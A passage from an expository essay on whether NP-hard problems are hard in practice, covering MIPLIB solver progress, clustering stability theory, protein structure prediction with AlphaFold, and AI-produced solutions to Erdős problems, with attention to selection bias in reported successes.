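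In MIPLIB 2017, an instance is easy if an ordinary solver on a desktop computer can solve it within an hour, hard if someone has solved it with more time or with unusual methods or hardware, and open if nobody has reported a solution. MIPLIB's download page has a list of instance names for each status, and the sizes of these files roughly indicate progress. In November 2018 the open list was about 31% of the size of the full list. By January 2026 it had fallen to about 21%, while the easy list had grown from about 62% to 70%. If names are about equally long in each list, roughly a third of the open instances were solved in seven years.

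This progress counts against the idea that the unsolved instances are beyond reach, but it probably overstates what an ordinary user could expect. Open instances in a famous library attract people who enjoy a challenge, and an instance can be classed as "hard" even if solving it took special algorithms or hardware. Developers also test their solvers on the library, so Hooker would expect the solvers to improve more there than elsewhere. Some of the progress was also mistaken. MIPLIB's change log records that one update returned four instances to open status and that another corrected an instance listed as having no solution after one was found.

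The remaining open instances are also evidence that problems can be hard without being designed to be. MIPLIB's tag collection includes several course timetables in the same formulation from the same contributor. One with 17,264 variables is easy, while another with 11,863 is still open, and nothing in the listing suggests that anyone made the smaller one difficult on purpose. Five of the library's instances came from MIRPLib, a collection of ship-routing problems. Its maintainers reported that four of the five were classed as open, and that the best solutions MIPLIB listed for these four were far worse than those on their own site. They concluded that such instances remain difficult for commercial solvers unless someone writes an algorithm for them.

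### What a complete log would record

To find out how often solvers fail, someone would need a log of industrial solver calls from which nobody had removed the trivial, the hopeless or the embarrassing ones. The NEOS jobs come closest among the sources of MIPLIB, but the contributors began by discarding the quick ones, and people with confidential problems are unlikely to send them to a public server. A useful log would have to record:

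- the question that the user first wanted to answer, and every model written for it, including any that the user abandoned before running a solver;
- the solver and its settings, the computer, the time limit and the random seed (on some instances, changing only the seed altered Concorde's running time more than tenfold);
- how each run ended, whether with a proof of optimality, an answer within a stated tolerance, a proof that no solution exists, a timeout, a crash or a cancellation;
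- whether a separate program confirmed the answer, since on one MIPLIB submission seven solvers agreed on an optimum of 3.338 and the eighth declared 3.418 optimal;
- what the user did next, such as accepting the answer, splitting the problem, dropping a requirement or giving up.

The log would also have to link all the attempts at one question. Suppose a planner's model fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth after the planner drops a requirement. The success rate is 10% if we count every call and 100% if we count only the final model, yet the original question was never answered. Repeated successes can also inflate the rate, because a company that solves the same easy scheduling problem every night adds 365 successes a year.

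We cannot predict whether the success rate in such a log would be higher or lower than in the libraries. Calls too routine for a library to collect would raise it, and the abandoned models would lower it. Even a complete log would leave out the questions that people never tried to model because they assumed no solver could answer them.

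## Data sets that are worth clustering

Even a complete log of solver calls would not record how much each failure mattered. An optimist could accept that solvers fail on many instances but argue that nobody needs those instances solved. Researchers in cluster analysis have stated this argument as a thesis and tried to prove it.

### Six points on a line

Clustering means dividing objects into groups so that similar objects end up together. In k-means clustering, the user chooses the number of groups, k, and the goal is to minimize the sum of the squared distances from each point to the mean of its group. Suppose the points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 on a line, with k = 2. The groups {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} have means 1 and 11, so the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4. Moving the point 10 into the first group would raise the sum to 63.25.

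Lloyd's algorithm, a popular method, starts from k trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Even from the poor trial centres 0 and 1, it finds the best grouping of the six points in two rounds. On other data it can stop at a grouping that is not the best.

Finding the best clustering is NP-hard because a method for doing so could also determine whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points match, which is itself NP-hard. The graph's n points can be placed in a space of many dimensions so that the squared distance between two points is 1 if they are not joined and slightly more than 1 if they are. A group's error is the sum of the squared distances between all its pairs, divided by its size, so a group of s points with no joined pair has an error of (s − 1)/2. Three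 such groups have a total error of (n − 3)/2, whatever their sizes, and any joined pair inside a group adds to that. The lowest total error for three groups is therefore exactly (n − 3)/2 if the graph has a valid colouring, and higher if it has none.

This argument uses many dimensions, but *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities* (2026) cites proofs that k-means is NP-hard even for points in a plane, if k can grow with the data.

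### Easy or pointless

Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012), in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, argue that these proofs concern the wrong task. People cluster data to find a meaningful grouping, and if the data contain none, the optimal division is of no interest. Daniely and colleagues summarize this as "clustering is either easy or pointless", and credit the paper's title to a remark by Tali Tishby.

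They call a clustering good if every group holds at least a fixed share of the points and every point's average distance to any other group is at least γ times its average distance to its own, for some γ above 1. The six points have a good clustering with γ = 9. For any fixed share and γ, they prove that an algorithm can find every good clustering in polynomial time. The algorithm draws a small random sample, tries every division of it into groups, and assigns each remaining point to the sample group closest to it on average. If a good clustering exists, one of these divisions matches it on the sample and will very probably reproduce it on the rest. The sample only needs to grow with the logarithm of n, so the number of divisions to try is polynomial.

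For at most three groups and γ = 2, though, the constants in the proof give a polynomial of degree nearly 8,000, which is too high to be practical. Daniely and colleagues believe this could be improved.

The difficulty is more serious when there may be many small groups. Daniely and colleagues give a fast algorithm for a version of this problem with γ above 3, but prove that at γ = 5/2 it is NP-hard to decide whether a good clustering exists. At that value, every point is on average two and a half times closer to its own group than to any other, so a clustering can be meaningful by their own standard and still be hard to find.

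### Stability and separation

The most studied alternative definition of a clear grouping comes from Yonatan Bilu and Nati Linial. They call a data set stable by a factor α if its best clustering stays the best when each distance is multiplied by any number between 1 and α, which can differ for each pair of points. *Clustering under Perturbation Resilience* (2011) explains that the distances in real data are often rough measures of similarity, so a clustering means little if a small error in them would change it.

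Stability by a factor α implies that every point is α times closer to its own centre than to any other centre, which makes clustering easy when α is large enough. Suppose α is five, and let D be the distance between two centres. A point at distance a from its own centre is at most a + D from the other one, so 5a < a + D, and a is less than D/4. Two points in the same group are then less than D/2 apart, and two points in different groups are more than D/2 apart.

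So a simple program can start with every point on its own and keep merging the two nearest groups. It never adds outside points to an incomplete group, because some missing member is always closer, so every group of the best clustering appears at some stage of the merging. The mergers form a tree. For each branch, the program computes the best way to divide it into one group, two groups and so on up to k, by combining the results for its two sub-branches.

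*Data Stability in Clustering* (2011) lowers the factor for this method from five to 2 + √3, or about 3.7. *Clustering under Perturbation Stability in Near-Linear Time* (Agarwal, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives exact algorithms for that factor, with running time nearly proportional to the number of points when there are few dimensions. Cleverer methods need less stability. *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Stable Instances of Euclidean k-Means* (2018) recounts how the factor sufficient for a polynomial-time algorithm fell from 3 to 1 + √2 and then to 2.

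Under another kind of condition, a data set is well separated if the sum of squared distances from points to their group centers is much smaller with k groups than with k − 1. For the six points, this sum is 154 with one group and 4 with two, a ratio of 38.5.

### What Ben-David asked for

In *Clustering is Easy When ... What?*, Ben-David (2015) set out requirements for a condition that would support the thesis. The condition should plausibly hold for most data that people want to cluster, and some efficient algorithm should provably find a good clustering whenever it holds. Ideally, the condition could also be tested efficiently, and the proof would cover an algorithm people already use.

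He then worked out how strong each condition must be for its theorem to guarantee a fast algorithm even when k is large. In the table, a group's radius is the average distance from its points to its centre.

| Condition | Strength needed |
|---|---|
| Separation: k groups cost much less than k − 1 | The cost must fall by a factor of at least 200 |
| Unique optimum: all clusterings of nearly the lowest cost are nearly identical | For almost every point, the nearest other centre must be farther than its own by 20 average radii |
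| Deletion stability: removing a centre and moving its points to another raises the cost by a fixed factor | Most groups must be about log k radii away from every outside point |

The six points have a ratio of 38.5, which fails the separation requirement by a factor of five. To pass, the two groups would need centres about 23 apart instead of 10. Ben-David describes the requirement as centres 200 times as far apart as the average radius. That description seems too strict, because the k-means cost uses squared distances and a factor of about 35 is enough for the six points. But the requirement still excludes many data sets in which anyone could see the groups.

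Stability by a factor of 2 is milder. For round groups of equal size, it implies an empty gap at least half as wide as a group. But *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (Ben-David, 2015), the longer version of the paper, points out that the range between hard and trivial problems is narrow here. If points are only slightly less than twice as close to their own centre as to any other, finding the best clustering can be NP-hard, at least for unlimited k, general distances and a cost that adds distances rather than their squares. When the factor is above 2 + √3, the merging program solves the problem.

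These conditions are also hard to test, because they all describe the best clustering, which is NP-hard to find. A clustering that looks clear need not be the best. For example, 999 points could be spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, with one more point 10 away from the disc's centre. If the disc is one group and the distant point is the other, every point is at least nine times closer to its own group's centre than to the other. But cutting the disc in half and adding the distant point to one of the halves gives a lower value of the clustering objective.

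Ben-David concluded that theory was still far from supporting the thesis. He believed that much practical data has meaningful clusterings that are not too hard to find, though people usually cannot tell whether these are optimal. He suspected that researchers had not found the right condition, and that it would not be another requirement for large gaps.

### Measurements on real data

Dutta, Vijayaraghavan and Wang (2017), in *Clustering Stable Instances of Euclidean k-means*, proposed a milder condition because they thought a factor of 2 unlikely in real data. They measured how far every point could move, as a share of the largest distance between group means, without changing the best clustering. They used four standard data sets: 178 wines in three classes, 150 irises in three, 1,372 banknotes in two and 20,000 printed letters in 26.

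The shares were at most about 1.2% for the wines, 0.6% for the irises, 0.18% for the banknotes and 0.003% for the letters. The true values may be lower, since Dutta and colleagues measured a geometric property that stability implies, on clusterings that nobody had proved optimal. Typical pairs of groups had higher values, around 4 to 13%, in the three data sets with more than two groups, but the condition has to hold for every pair.

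They also proved that a fast algorithm works when the gaps between groups are wide. It links every pair of points closer than some threshold and uses the means of the k largest linked sets as starting centres. In the least demanding setting, one step of the proof requires a gap 200 times as wide as the distance a group extends from its mean towards its neighbour. The largest such ratio in the data was 7.7, even after they set aside a tenth of the points.

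Still, the algorithm followed by Lloyd's algorithm matched the best of 100 runs of a standard method on the banknote data and came within 3% of it on the letter data. The data were therefore easy in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

Cohen-Addad and Schwiegelshohn (2017), in *On the Local Structure of Stable Clustering Instances*, used artificial data so they could check whether the clustering mattered. They drew points from up to 100 overlapping clouds and called a setting relevant if grouping the points by their true clouds gave an objective value at most 5% above the optimum. In relevant settings, a measure of stability was above 0.001, and in the others it was often below one ten-millionth. The thesis predicts this pattern. However, their guarantee is for local search, a method that improves a clustering by exchanging a few centres at a time. At a stability of 0.001, the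 guarantee allows exchanges of about 100,000 centres at once, which with 100 groups amounts to trying every possible set of centres.

*An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) makes some progress on testing. It gives a check that proves a finished clustering optimal if the gaps between its clusters are wide enough, but concedes that the required gaps are as impractical as the ones Ben-David criticised.

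The best evidence comes from a related problem in computer vision, where a program assigns a depth to every part of a scene from two photographs. *Block Stability for MAP Inference* (2018) reports that real instances seem to have some stability. *Beyond Perturbation Stability* (2021) certifies that several real instances become stable after small changes to a few of their numbers. A theorem then guarantees that a fast relaxation recovers most of the right answer. Real data can meet this condition, which is not clearly true of any of the clustering conditions.

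### Arora's suggestion

In the comments on Barak's post *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?*, the complexity theorist Sanjeev Arora, signing as Sanjeev, made a suggestion that resembles the clustering thesis. Barak had given the example of splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers, with n entries along each side, into a sum of simple pieces. For n = 100, the pieces are uniquely determined as long as there are no more than roughly n², or 10,000, but Barak knew of no efficient method for finding n^1.6, or about 1,600. Arora replied that perhaps nobody ever needs that many. He was unsure about this problem, but in the related problem of learning a "dictionary" of basic patterns from data, he thought very large dictionaries might make no sense.

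He later added that the link need not hold in both directions, since natural conditions on the input can make a problem easy even in its hard range. He also mentioned experiments by Nati Srebro in which the data could be fitted by a neural network of size k. Existing algorithms struggled to find such a network but found one of size k³ much more easily, and this looser version of the task was just as useful. Barak called the original suggestion "a big if", and neither of them offered a way to measure usefulness separately from difficulty.

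### When a failure does not matter

Like Arora's suggestion, the thesis would let an optimist accept that the solved instances are a biased sample. This works only if someone can tell whether an instance matters without looking at whether a solver succeeded.

Sometimes this is possible. Ben-David mentions finding duplicate patient records from several hospitals. Each record belongs to one patient whether or not a program can work out which, so a program that fails has missed something real. The letters are a similar case. Judged by stability, that data set hardly deserves clustering, but it does contain 26 letters. (The best k-means clustering might not recover them anyway, because flat boundaries always separate k-means groups, and the true classes in these data sets generally don't divide that way.)

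In other applications the data have no hidden grouping, but the k-means cost still matters. Suppose a company has six customers at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 and wants three depots. There are two ways to pair neighbours, each with a cost of 1.5, and a tiny movement of one customer can change which is best. The choice between them is meaningless to someone looking for natural groups. The company can use either, but it has good reason to avoid pairing opposite corners, which has a cost of 6. Ben-David gives facility placement as a task where having several near-optimal answers does no harm. The company therefore doesn't need the exact optimum, but it still needs an answer close to it. According to *Sets Clustering* (2020), even getting within some fixed percentage of the lowest k-means cost is NP-hard in general.

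When an algorithm's failure is the only evidence that a data set is not worth clustering, saying "it does not matter" just renames the failure. An analyst who runs Lloyd's algorithm from several starting points and gets a different answer each time may conclude that the data have no clusters. That could be true, or the algorithm could have missed a clear grouping, as the NP-hardness result at γ = 5/2 allows. Since nobody can test the conditions efficiently, the analyst may never find out which is true.

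The thesis also depends on what clustering is for. If the aim is to discover clear structure, a lack of structure can make the search hard and the answer worthless. A cipher's key, however, is unique and valuable no matter how hard it is to find, and a bug in a circuit likewise matters to the circuit's users. To extend the thesis to such goals, someone would have to record what a solution is worth before running the solver, then compare the failures with the successes.

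## Proteins chosen by evolution and by experimenters

In every case so far, people made or picked the instances, so they could have favored easy ones. Natural proteins are different because nobody designed them. Programs now predict the shapes of many natural proteins well, even though a standard model of the task is NP-hard, and some optimists conclude that nature produces easy problems without human involvement.

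### Folding on a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most proteins fold into a particular shape, the native structure, which largely determines what they do. Structure prediction means working out the native structure from the order of the amino acids. Biochemists have long assumed that the native structure is the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the one in which the chain is most stable, so prediction looks like a search for the minimum free energy.

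A protein chain has too many possible shapes to find its native structure by trying them all. Karplus (1997) calculates that the search would take about 10⁵² years for a chain of 100 amino acids, assuming about 10⁷⁰ shapes and 10⁻¹¹ seconds per shape. Real proteins generally fold in milliseconds to seconds. Biologists call this contrast Levinthal's paradox, after Cyrus Levinthal, who concluded in the 1960s that a chain must follow some path to its native structure.

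The best-known simplification is Ken Dill's H-P model. Each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a square grid without crossing itself, and a folding scores one point for each pair of Hs that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The native structure is the folding with the highest score. *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* uses as its smallest example the chain HPPH, which has 36 possible foldings from a fixed starting point. In 8 of them, all rotations or reflections of the same U shape, the two ends are neighbours and score a point. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁴⁰ foldings.

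Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved that finding the best folding in this model is NP-complete. They began with a problem already known to be NP-complete, that of deciding whether a graph has a route between two given points that visits every other point exactly once. For a graph with n points, they constructed many strings, each with a middle part made mostly of Hs between two far longer tails of Ps. The middle part contains two copies of a code for one of the points. The codes of two joined points differ in 3.5n places, and those of unjoined points in 4n. In the best folding, the strings lie side by side and their middle parts form a large block, which loses contacts wherever neighbouring codes differ.

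Suppose the graph has ten points. If the route exists, the strings can follow its order, and each of the nine steps from one point to the next adds 2 × 35 = 70 losses, for a total of 630. If the route doesn't exist, at least one step adds 80, so the total is at least 640. Anyone who could always find the best folding could therefore tell whether the route exists. A longer argument covers the case where all the strings form a single chain.

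Crescenzi and colleagues present this as a more compelling form of Levinthal's paradox because it rules out every fast search method, not just blind search, unless P = NP. But their chains are very different from proteins. For ten points, the construction uses 1.8 × 10¹⁶ strings with about 4 × 10⁸¹ units in total, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The longest proteins have about 35,000 amino acids, according to *Natural protein sequences are more intrinsically disordered than random sequences* (2016). *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* (2013) adds that the proof allows more foldings than prediction programs do, and that even those programs allow biologically impossible shapes.

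A protein's folding time also depends on its size. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites an estimate by Finkelstein and Badretdinov that the worst-case folding time for n amino acids is roughly e^(n^(2/3)) nanoseconds, ignoring a correction and some constants close to 1. This gives about 2 seconds for 100 amino acids, 8 days for 200 and 900 years for 300. By this estimate, only long proteins need evolutionary selection to fold in time.

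### Does a protein find its lowest energy?

Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein*, proved a similar result for a more general model on a three-dimensional grid. They rejected the possibility that every real protein chain quickly reaches its lowest energy, because a computer could then solve an NP-hard problem quickly by simulating the folding atom by atom. Perhaps evolution has kept only proteins whose minimum is easy to find, or perhaps the native structure is the shape the folding path leads to, whether or not another shape has lower energy.

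They also described how evolution could turn the second kind of protein into the first. Suppose a protein works in one shape, but another, useless shape has lower energy. Selection removes mutations that badly destabilise the working shape and tends to keep those that stabilise it. Selection does not preserve the useless shape's stability, so random mutations gradually raise its energy until the working shape has the lowest energy. Unger and Moult suggested this selection effect almost three decades before programs could reliably predict protein structures.

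If a protein chain does get stuck above its energy minimum, the correct prediction is the shape it is stuck in. Finding the true minimum may then be intractable, but a biologist doesn't need it. Ngo and Marks (1992) said in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* that their hardness proof applied only to algorithms, and they left open how it relates to the behaviour of molecules.

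### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that protein folding was always likely to be tractable. In an online debate about whether an AI could design molecular machines, another participant suggested that folding might, in the worst case, behave like a secure hash, a function whose output changes completely when any part of the input changes. Yudkowsky replied that changing one amino acid would then produce an unrelated protein, and evolution could never improve a protein in small steps. Evolution did improve proteins this way, so he concluded that the space it searched must be highly regular.

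Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, as confirmation. By his account, he said in 2008 that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and others doubted that anything could. At the time he defended only the weaker claim that it could do so for proteins specially chosen to be predictable. AlphaFold 2 then predicted the structures of natural proteins in general, though it was far from superintelligent. *AlphaFold2*, a 2022 paper on disordered proteins, recounts that the network beat all other groups by a large margin at CASP14, a 2020 assessment in which programs predict structures that are not yet public. Yudkowsky argued that the sceptics' style of reasoning would also have ruled out AlphaFold 2.

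Protein folding doesn't behave like a hash function, where any change to the input scrambles the output, because related proteins with many different sequences share nearly the same structure. But evolution needs this regularity only among sequences close to proteins that already work. It also doesn't have to predict anything, because the organism makes the protein and then survives or doesn't. A space of proteins that is easy to explore by experiment could therefore still take a lot of computation to explore by calculation.

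A later critic on the same network of forums disputed the inference from evolution to prediction. Evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of parallel trials, so its success sets no limit on how long an algorithm would need. Natural proteins also occupy a tiny, highly patterned part of the space of possible sequences. On this view, training gave AlphaFold 2 a great deal of information about that part, and its success is not evidence about folding in general. The critic added that any program specialised in this way is guaranteed to fail on other sequences.

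That last claim is too strong. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness implies that no fast program is right about every chain, but a program trained on natural proteins may still be right about many other chains. Evolution also had limited resources. The 2016 paper on disorder cites estimates that nature has explored between 10²¹ and 10⁴³ proteins since life began, while there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids. So evolution found working proteins after trying a minute fraction of them.

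This could be because the space is regular, as Yudkowsky says, or because working proteins are common enough to find by chance. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* (2007) describes experiments that recovered rare working proteins from random libraries of up to 10¹³ sequences, again an extremely sparse sample. Evolution could have started from proteins found by chance and needed regularity only to improve them.

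Most replies to the critic were about using AI to edit the text, but earlier discussions had produced better answers. A commenter with a doctorate in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, said that only a tiny share of sequences fold the same way each time, and that copies of a random sequence usually form a "gummy mess". Cells also contain chaperones, proteins that help others fold, and destroy some of the copies that misfold. The commenter agreed that nature doesn't solve the general problem, and said evolution had found the useful sequences.

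### Natural chains and random ones

If evolution has selected easy instances, amino acid chains that no organism ever needed should be harder to fold or to predict. In *Protein Folding Absent Selection*, LaBean, Butt and colleagues (2011) asked whether proteins fold because evolution selected them or because folding is common among all sequences. They made random chains of 71 amino acids, with roughly the average composition of natural compact proteins, and found that structural features of folded proteins were widespread among them.

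Later work supports this. *Random protein sequences can form defined secondary structures and are well-tolerated* (2017) states its main result in its title. Secondary structures are the local coils and strands that make up a protein's full shape. In *Modern and prebiotic amino acids support distinct structural profiles in proteins* (2022), between 20% and 50% of a library of random proteins with a natural mix of amino acids stayed dissolved at 30 to 37 °C, and adding chaperones could keep more of it dissolved. So random chains do not all clump together, although many do.

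*Experimental characterization of de novo proteins and their unevolved random-sequence counterparts* (2023) provides the most direct comparison. De novo proteins arose recently from DNA that previously coded for no protein, so selection has had little time to act on them. The experimenters took 1,800 probable examples from humans and flies and made 1,800 random chains with the same lengths and the same proportions of amino acids. They exposed both sets to enzymes that cut proteins, since a well-folded chain is harder to cut. The two sets had similar resistance overall, but the natural proteins were moderately more soluble.

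This is close to the comparison we want, because the two sets differ mainly in their history. It suggests that a short period of selection improves solubility before it improves folding. It is weaker evidence about old proteins, which have been through far more selection. The experiment also covered only chains of 44 to 66 amino acids, which would fold quickly anyway by the folding-time estimate above.

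Solubility and resistance to enzymes are also weak signs of a native structure. A chain can have local coils and still switch between many overall shapes. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (2021) explains what selection may have added. A chain is frustrated if no single shape satisfies all the attractions between its parts at once. Natural proteins are minimally frustrated: most attractions favour the same shape, so the energy falls as the chain approaches it, like the sides of a funnel. This would explain both how proteins avoid Levinthal's search and why their structures can be predicted. A frustrated random chain could have many shapes with nearly the same energy. Predicting its structure would be hard partly because there might be no single structure to find, just as some data has no clear clusters.

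Evolution does not always select for folding, however, because selection acts on what a protein does for the organism, and a protein can be useful without a fixed shape. Many natural proteins have disordered regions, which keep changing shape, and some have no fixed structure at all. The 2016 paper reports that natural sequences are more disordered than random ones, the opposite of what would happen if evolution simply filtered for foldability. *Sequence, Structure, and Functional Space of Drosophila De Novo Proteins* (2024) notes that newly emerged fly proteins appear more disordered than long-conserved ones, partly because of the composition of their DNA.

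### Proteins that laboratories managed to determine

Laboratory work adds a second filter. A program can learn from a protein's structure only if somebody has determined it, and until recently that usually meant growing a crystal of the protein and examining it with X-rays.

From about 2000, several countries ran structural genomics projects to determine large numbers of protein structures. For each target, a laboratory had to copy the gene into a host such as a bacterium, get the host to make the protein, purify the protein and usually crystallise it. Some targets failed at each stage. According to the projects' shared register, fewer than one in ten cloned targets led to a published structure.

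DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and CASP tests programs on structures that laboratories have recently determined. A protein whose structure no laboratory has determined could not appear in either set. AlphaFold 2's CASP score therefore measures how well it predicts the structures of the kind of protein that experimenters can solve.

A protein that is hard to study in the laboratory isn't necessarily hard to predict, though. Many proteins in cell membranes fold reliably but are difficult to purify and crystallise, and experiments on others fail because the host bacterium doesn't produce them. Experimental selection is much more closely related to the difficulty of prediction for disordered proteins. X-rays give a clear picture only of parts that hold the same position in every copy of the molecule, so the archive contains few examples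 of chains that keep moving.

*Comparative evaluation of AlphaFold2 and disorder predictors for prediction of intrinsic disorder* (Zhao, Ghadermarzi and Kurgan, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2 with 20 programs built to predict disorder, using 646 proteins. AlphaFold 2 had an F1 score of 0.59 for identifying fully disordered proteins, compared with 0.91 for the best specialised program. A program scores 1 if it finds every such protein and raises no false alarms. AlphaFold 2's estimates of how much of a protein is disordered were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the best specialised program. It also took about 1,200 seconds per protein, while several programs that did better took about 20.

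So a program made to recognise disorder can do it fairly easily, but nobody can yet describe well how a disordered protein behaves. *AlphaFold2* explains that these proteins work as a changing collection of shapes with similar energies. It also lists the folding path, the effects of mutations and the influence of the surrounding solution as open problems. AlphaFold 2 solved protein folding only if the problem is to find the stable shape of a protein that has one.

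### What AlphaFold 2 learns from related proteins

AlphaFold 2 also benefits from evolution because it normally collects related sequences from other species and lines them up before predicting a structure. Suppose that amino acids 12 and 80 have opposite charges and touch in the folded protein. A mutation that reverses the charge at 12 weakens the contact, and a second mutation that reverses the charge at 80 restores it. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools for de novo emerged proteins* (2023) explains that AlphaFold 2 uses such correlations to infer which amino acids are close together.

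These correlations exist because organisms with broken proteins left fewer descendants. In effect, natural selection has tested many variants in each protein family, and AlphaFold 2 uses the results. One commenter made this objection to Yudkowsky and added that a method that needs natural relatives isn't good enough for inventing proteins from scratch. DeepMind reported in its 2021 paper on the program that accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

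Newer programs rely less on alignments. ESMFold, from Meta, uses a language model trained on millions of individual protein sequences, so it can predict a structure without aligning related sequences. But those sequences also come from nature, and the model may have learnt the same correlations that alignments show.

Orr and Bateman (2026) tested ESMFold, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on spurious proteins in *Folding the unfoldable 2*. These are sequences that entered databases because software mistook a stretch of DNA for a gene, so no organism is known to make them. In theory they should not fold, but all three programs gave the short ones unexpectedly high confidence scores. The programs were better at telling real proteins from spurious ones when the sequences were longer than 100 amino acids.

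This looks like overconfidence outside the selected sample, as the critics would expect. But the random-chain experiments leave open the possibility that some short spurious sequences would fold if a cell made them. Nobody has determined these structures, so confidence scores alone can't show which explanation is right. The programs' lower confidence for longer chains fits the idea that evolution's selection matters more in longer proteins.

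### Proteins chosen to be predictable

Even if natural proteins are a selected sample, an engineer designing a new protein can select too. The engineer doesn't have to predict the shapes of arbitrary chains and can discard every candidate whose shape is uncertain. Yudkowsky's 2008 claim was already about proteins chosen in this way. He has since argued that it would be strange if machine learning could predict natural proteins in general while a superintelligence could not find a few artificial ones with steep energy funnels and predictable steps.

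NP-hardness doesn't rule out this plan, because the designer needs only one good chain for each purpose. Even the H-P model has suitable candidates, as the title of *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model* indicates. But such chains can be hard to find. *Transferable Coarse-Grained Potential for De Novo Protein Folding and Design* (2014) reports that, with a few notable exceptions, researchers had until then found it extremely difficult to construct sequences that fold into a given structure. One exception was a procedure from David Baker's group that selected sequences with little frustration.

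Success rates have risen a great deal since then. The program BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 itself to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Its developers reported in 2025 that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target. These proteins have no evolutionary history of their own, yet the predictor was accurate enough to be useful. This strongly supports the designer's reply and counts against the critic's claim that such programs must fail on anything evolution didn't produce.

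These percentages describe designs that have passed a filter, since developers normally test only candidates in which a predictor has high confidence. This filtering does little harm to designers, because rejecting a candidate on a computer takes little effort. The percentages would mislead only if they were used to estimate how predictable new proteins are in general.

It is harder to say how many useful functions a predictable protein can perform. Chai Discovery, a company that develops design software, reported in 2025 that about 68% of the miniproteins designed by its model Chai-2 bound their targets, but only 16% of the antibodies did. Miniproteins are small and compact, while antibodies bind mainly through flexible loops, so a designer who needs an antibody has less freedom to choose a rigid, predictable shape. The company tested at most 20 antibody designs per target and found a working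 antibody for half of its 52 targets. These are the company's own figures, and more attempts might have succeeded on some of the remaining targets.

Binding is also a more modest goal than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. He has conceded that AlphaFold 2 didn't solve the full problem of getting from a desired chemical function to a protein that performs it in its wet surroundings, and said that this is why general-purpose molecular machines built from proteins don't yet exist. A protein that speeds up a reaction may have to hold several atoms in precise positions, move during the reaction, and avoid harming the cell around it. Each requirement rules out some of the predictable shapes. The binder results show that enough shapes remain for many targets, but not whether enough remain for a complicated machine.

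## AI results on open mathematical problems

Searching for a proof is much like searching for a solution to a logical formula. A computer can quickly check a proof written out in full, but deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete. AI systems have nevertheless settled conjectures that had been open for decades. News of these results is subject to the same selection effects as news of solver successes, but in 2026 several groups published how many problems they had tried, so we can compare the announced successes with these totals.

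### Questions written for an exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions that experts wrote to test AI systems. Each question has a definite answer that its author knows, and about 41% of the questions are mathematical. One critic with a background in mathematics argued that they are easier than they seem. The organisers initially offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. With these prizes, a cautious contributor does better to submit several decent questions than to put all their effort into one excellent one. The critic concluded that most people probably sent in questions they already had, which were easy to state and to answer.

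The format also excludes much of what researchers are still working on. Suppose a market has n people on each side and everyone gets a partner from the other side. The matching is stable if no two people prefer each other to their partners. Mathematicians can construct markets with about 2.28ⁿ stable matchings, and have proved that no market has more than about 3.55ⁿ. Nobody knows the true maximum, so an examiner can't ask for it. The examiner could ask for a market with 2.28ⁿ stable matchings, but that is easier than the original research because the solver is told what to aim for.

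Reviewers with little time may also judge a question's difficulty by its jargon. They would then accept routine questions written in specialised language and overlook hard ones written plainly. The critic judged the mathematical questions to be roughly at the level of tests for first- and second-year doctoral students.

The argument about prizes is plausible but rests on little data, since the critic knew only about five people who had seriously contributed. The organisers also filtered in the opposite direction by rejecting questions that leading models could already answer. The point about format is stronger, because an exam with an answer key can't include a problem that nobody has solved.

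### Announced solutions to Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of questions, mostly about numbers and combinations of objects, and left many unsolved. He could not have chosen them to suit AI systems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems on the site, of which 652 were unsolved.

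On the Erdős Problems website, "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the site's problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard these as low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 was a question from the 2012 contest that selected China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was still open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

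Later results were much more impressive. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Bloom had criticised the use of his site to measure AI progress, but he called the solutions to this and two other famous problems a watershed.

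None of these announcements gives a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also complained that companies often don't disclose what the attempts cost, how much human experts helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

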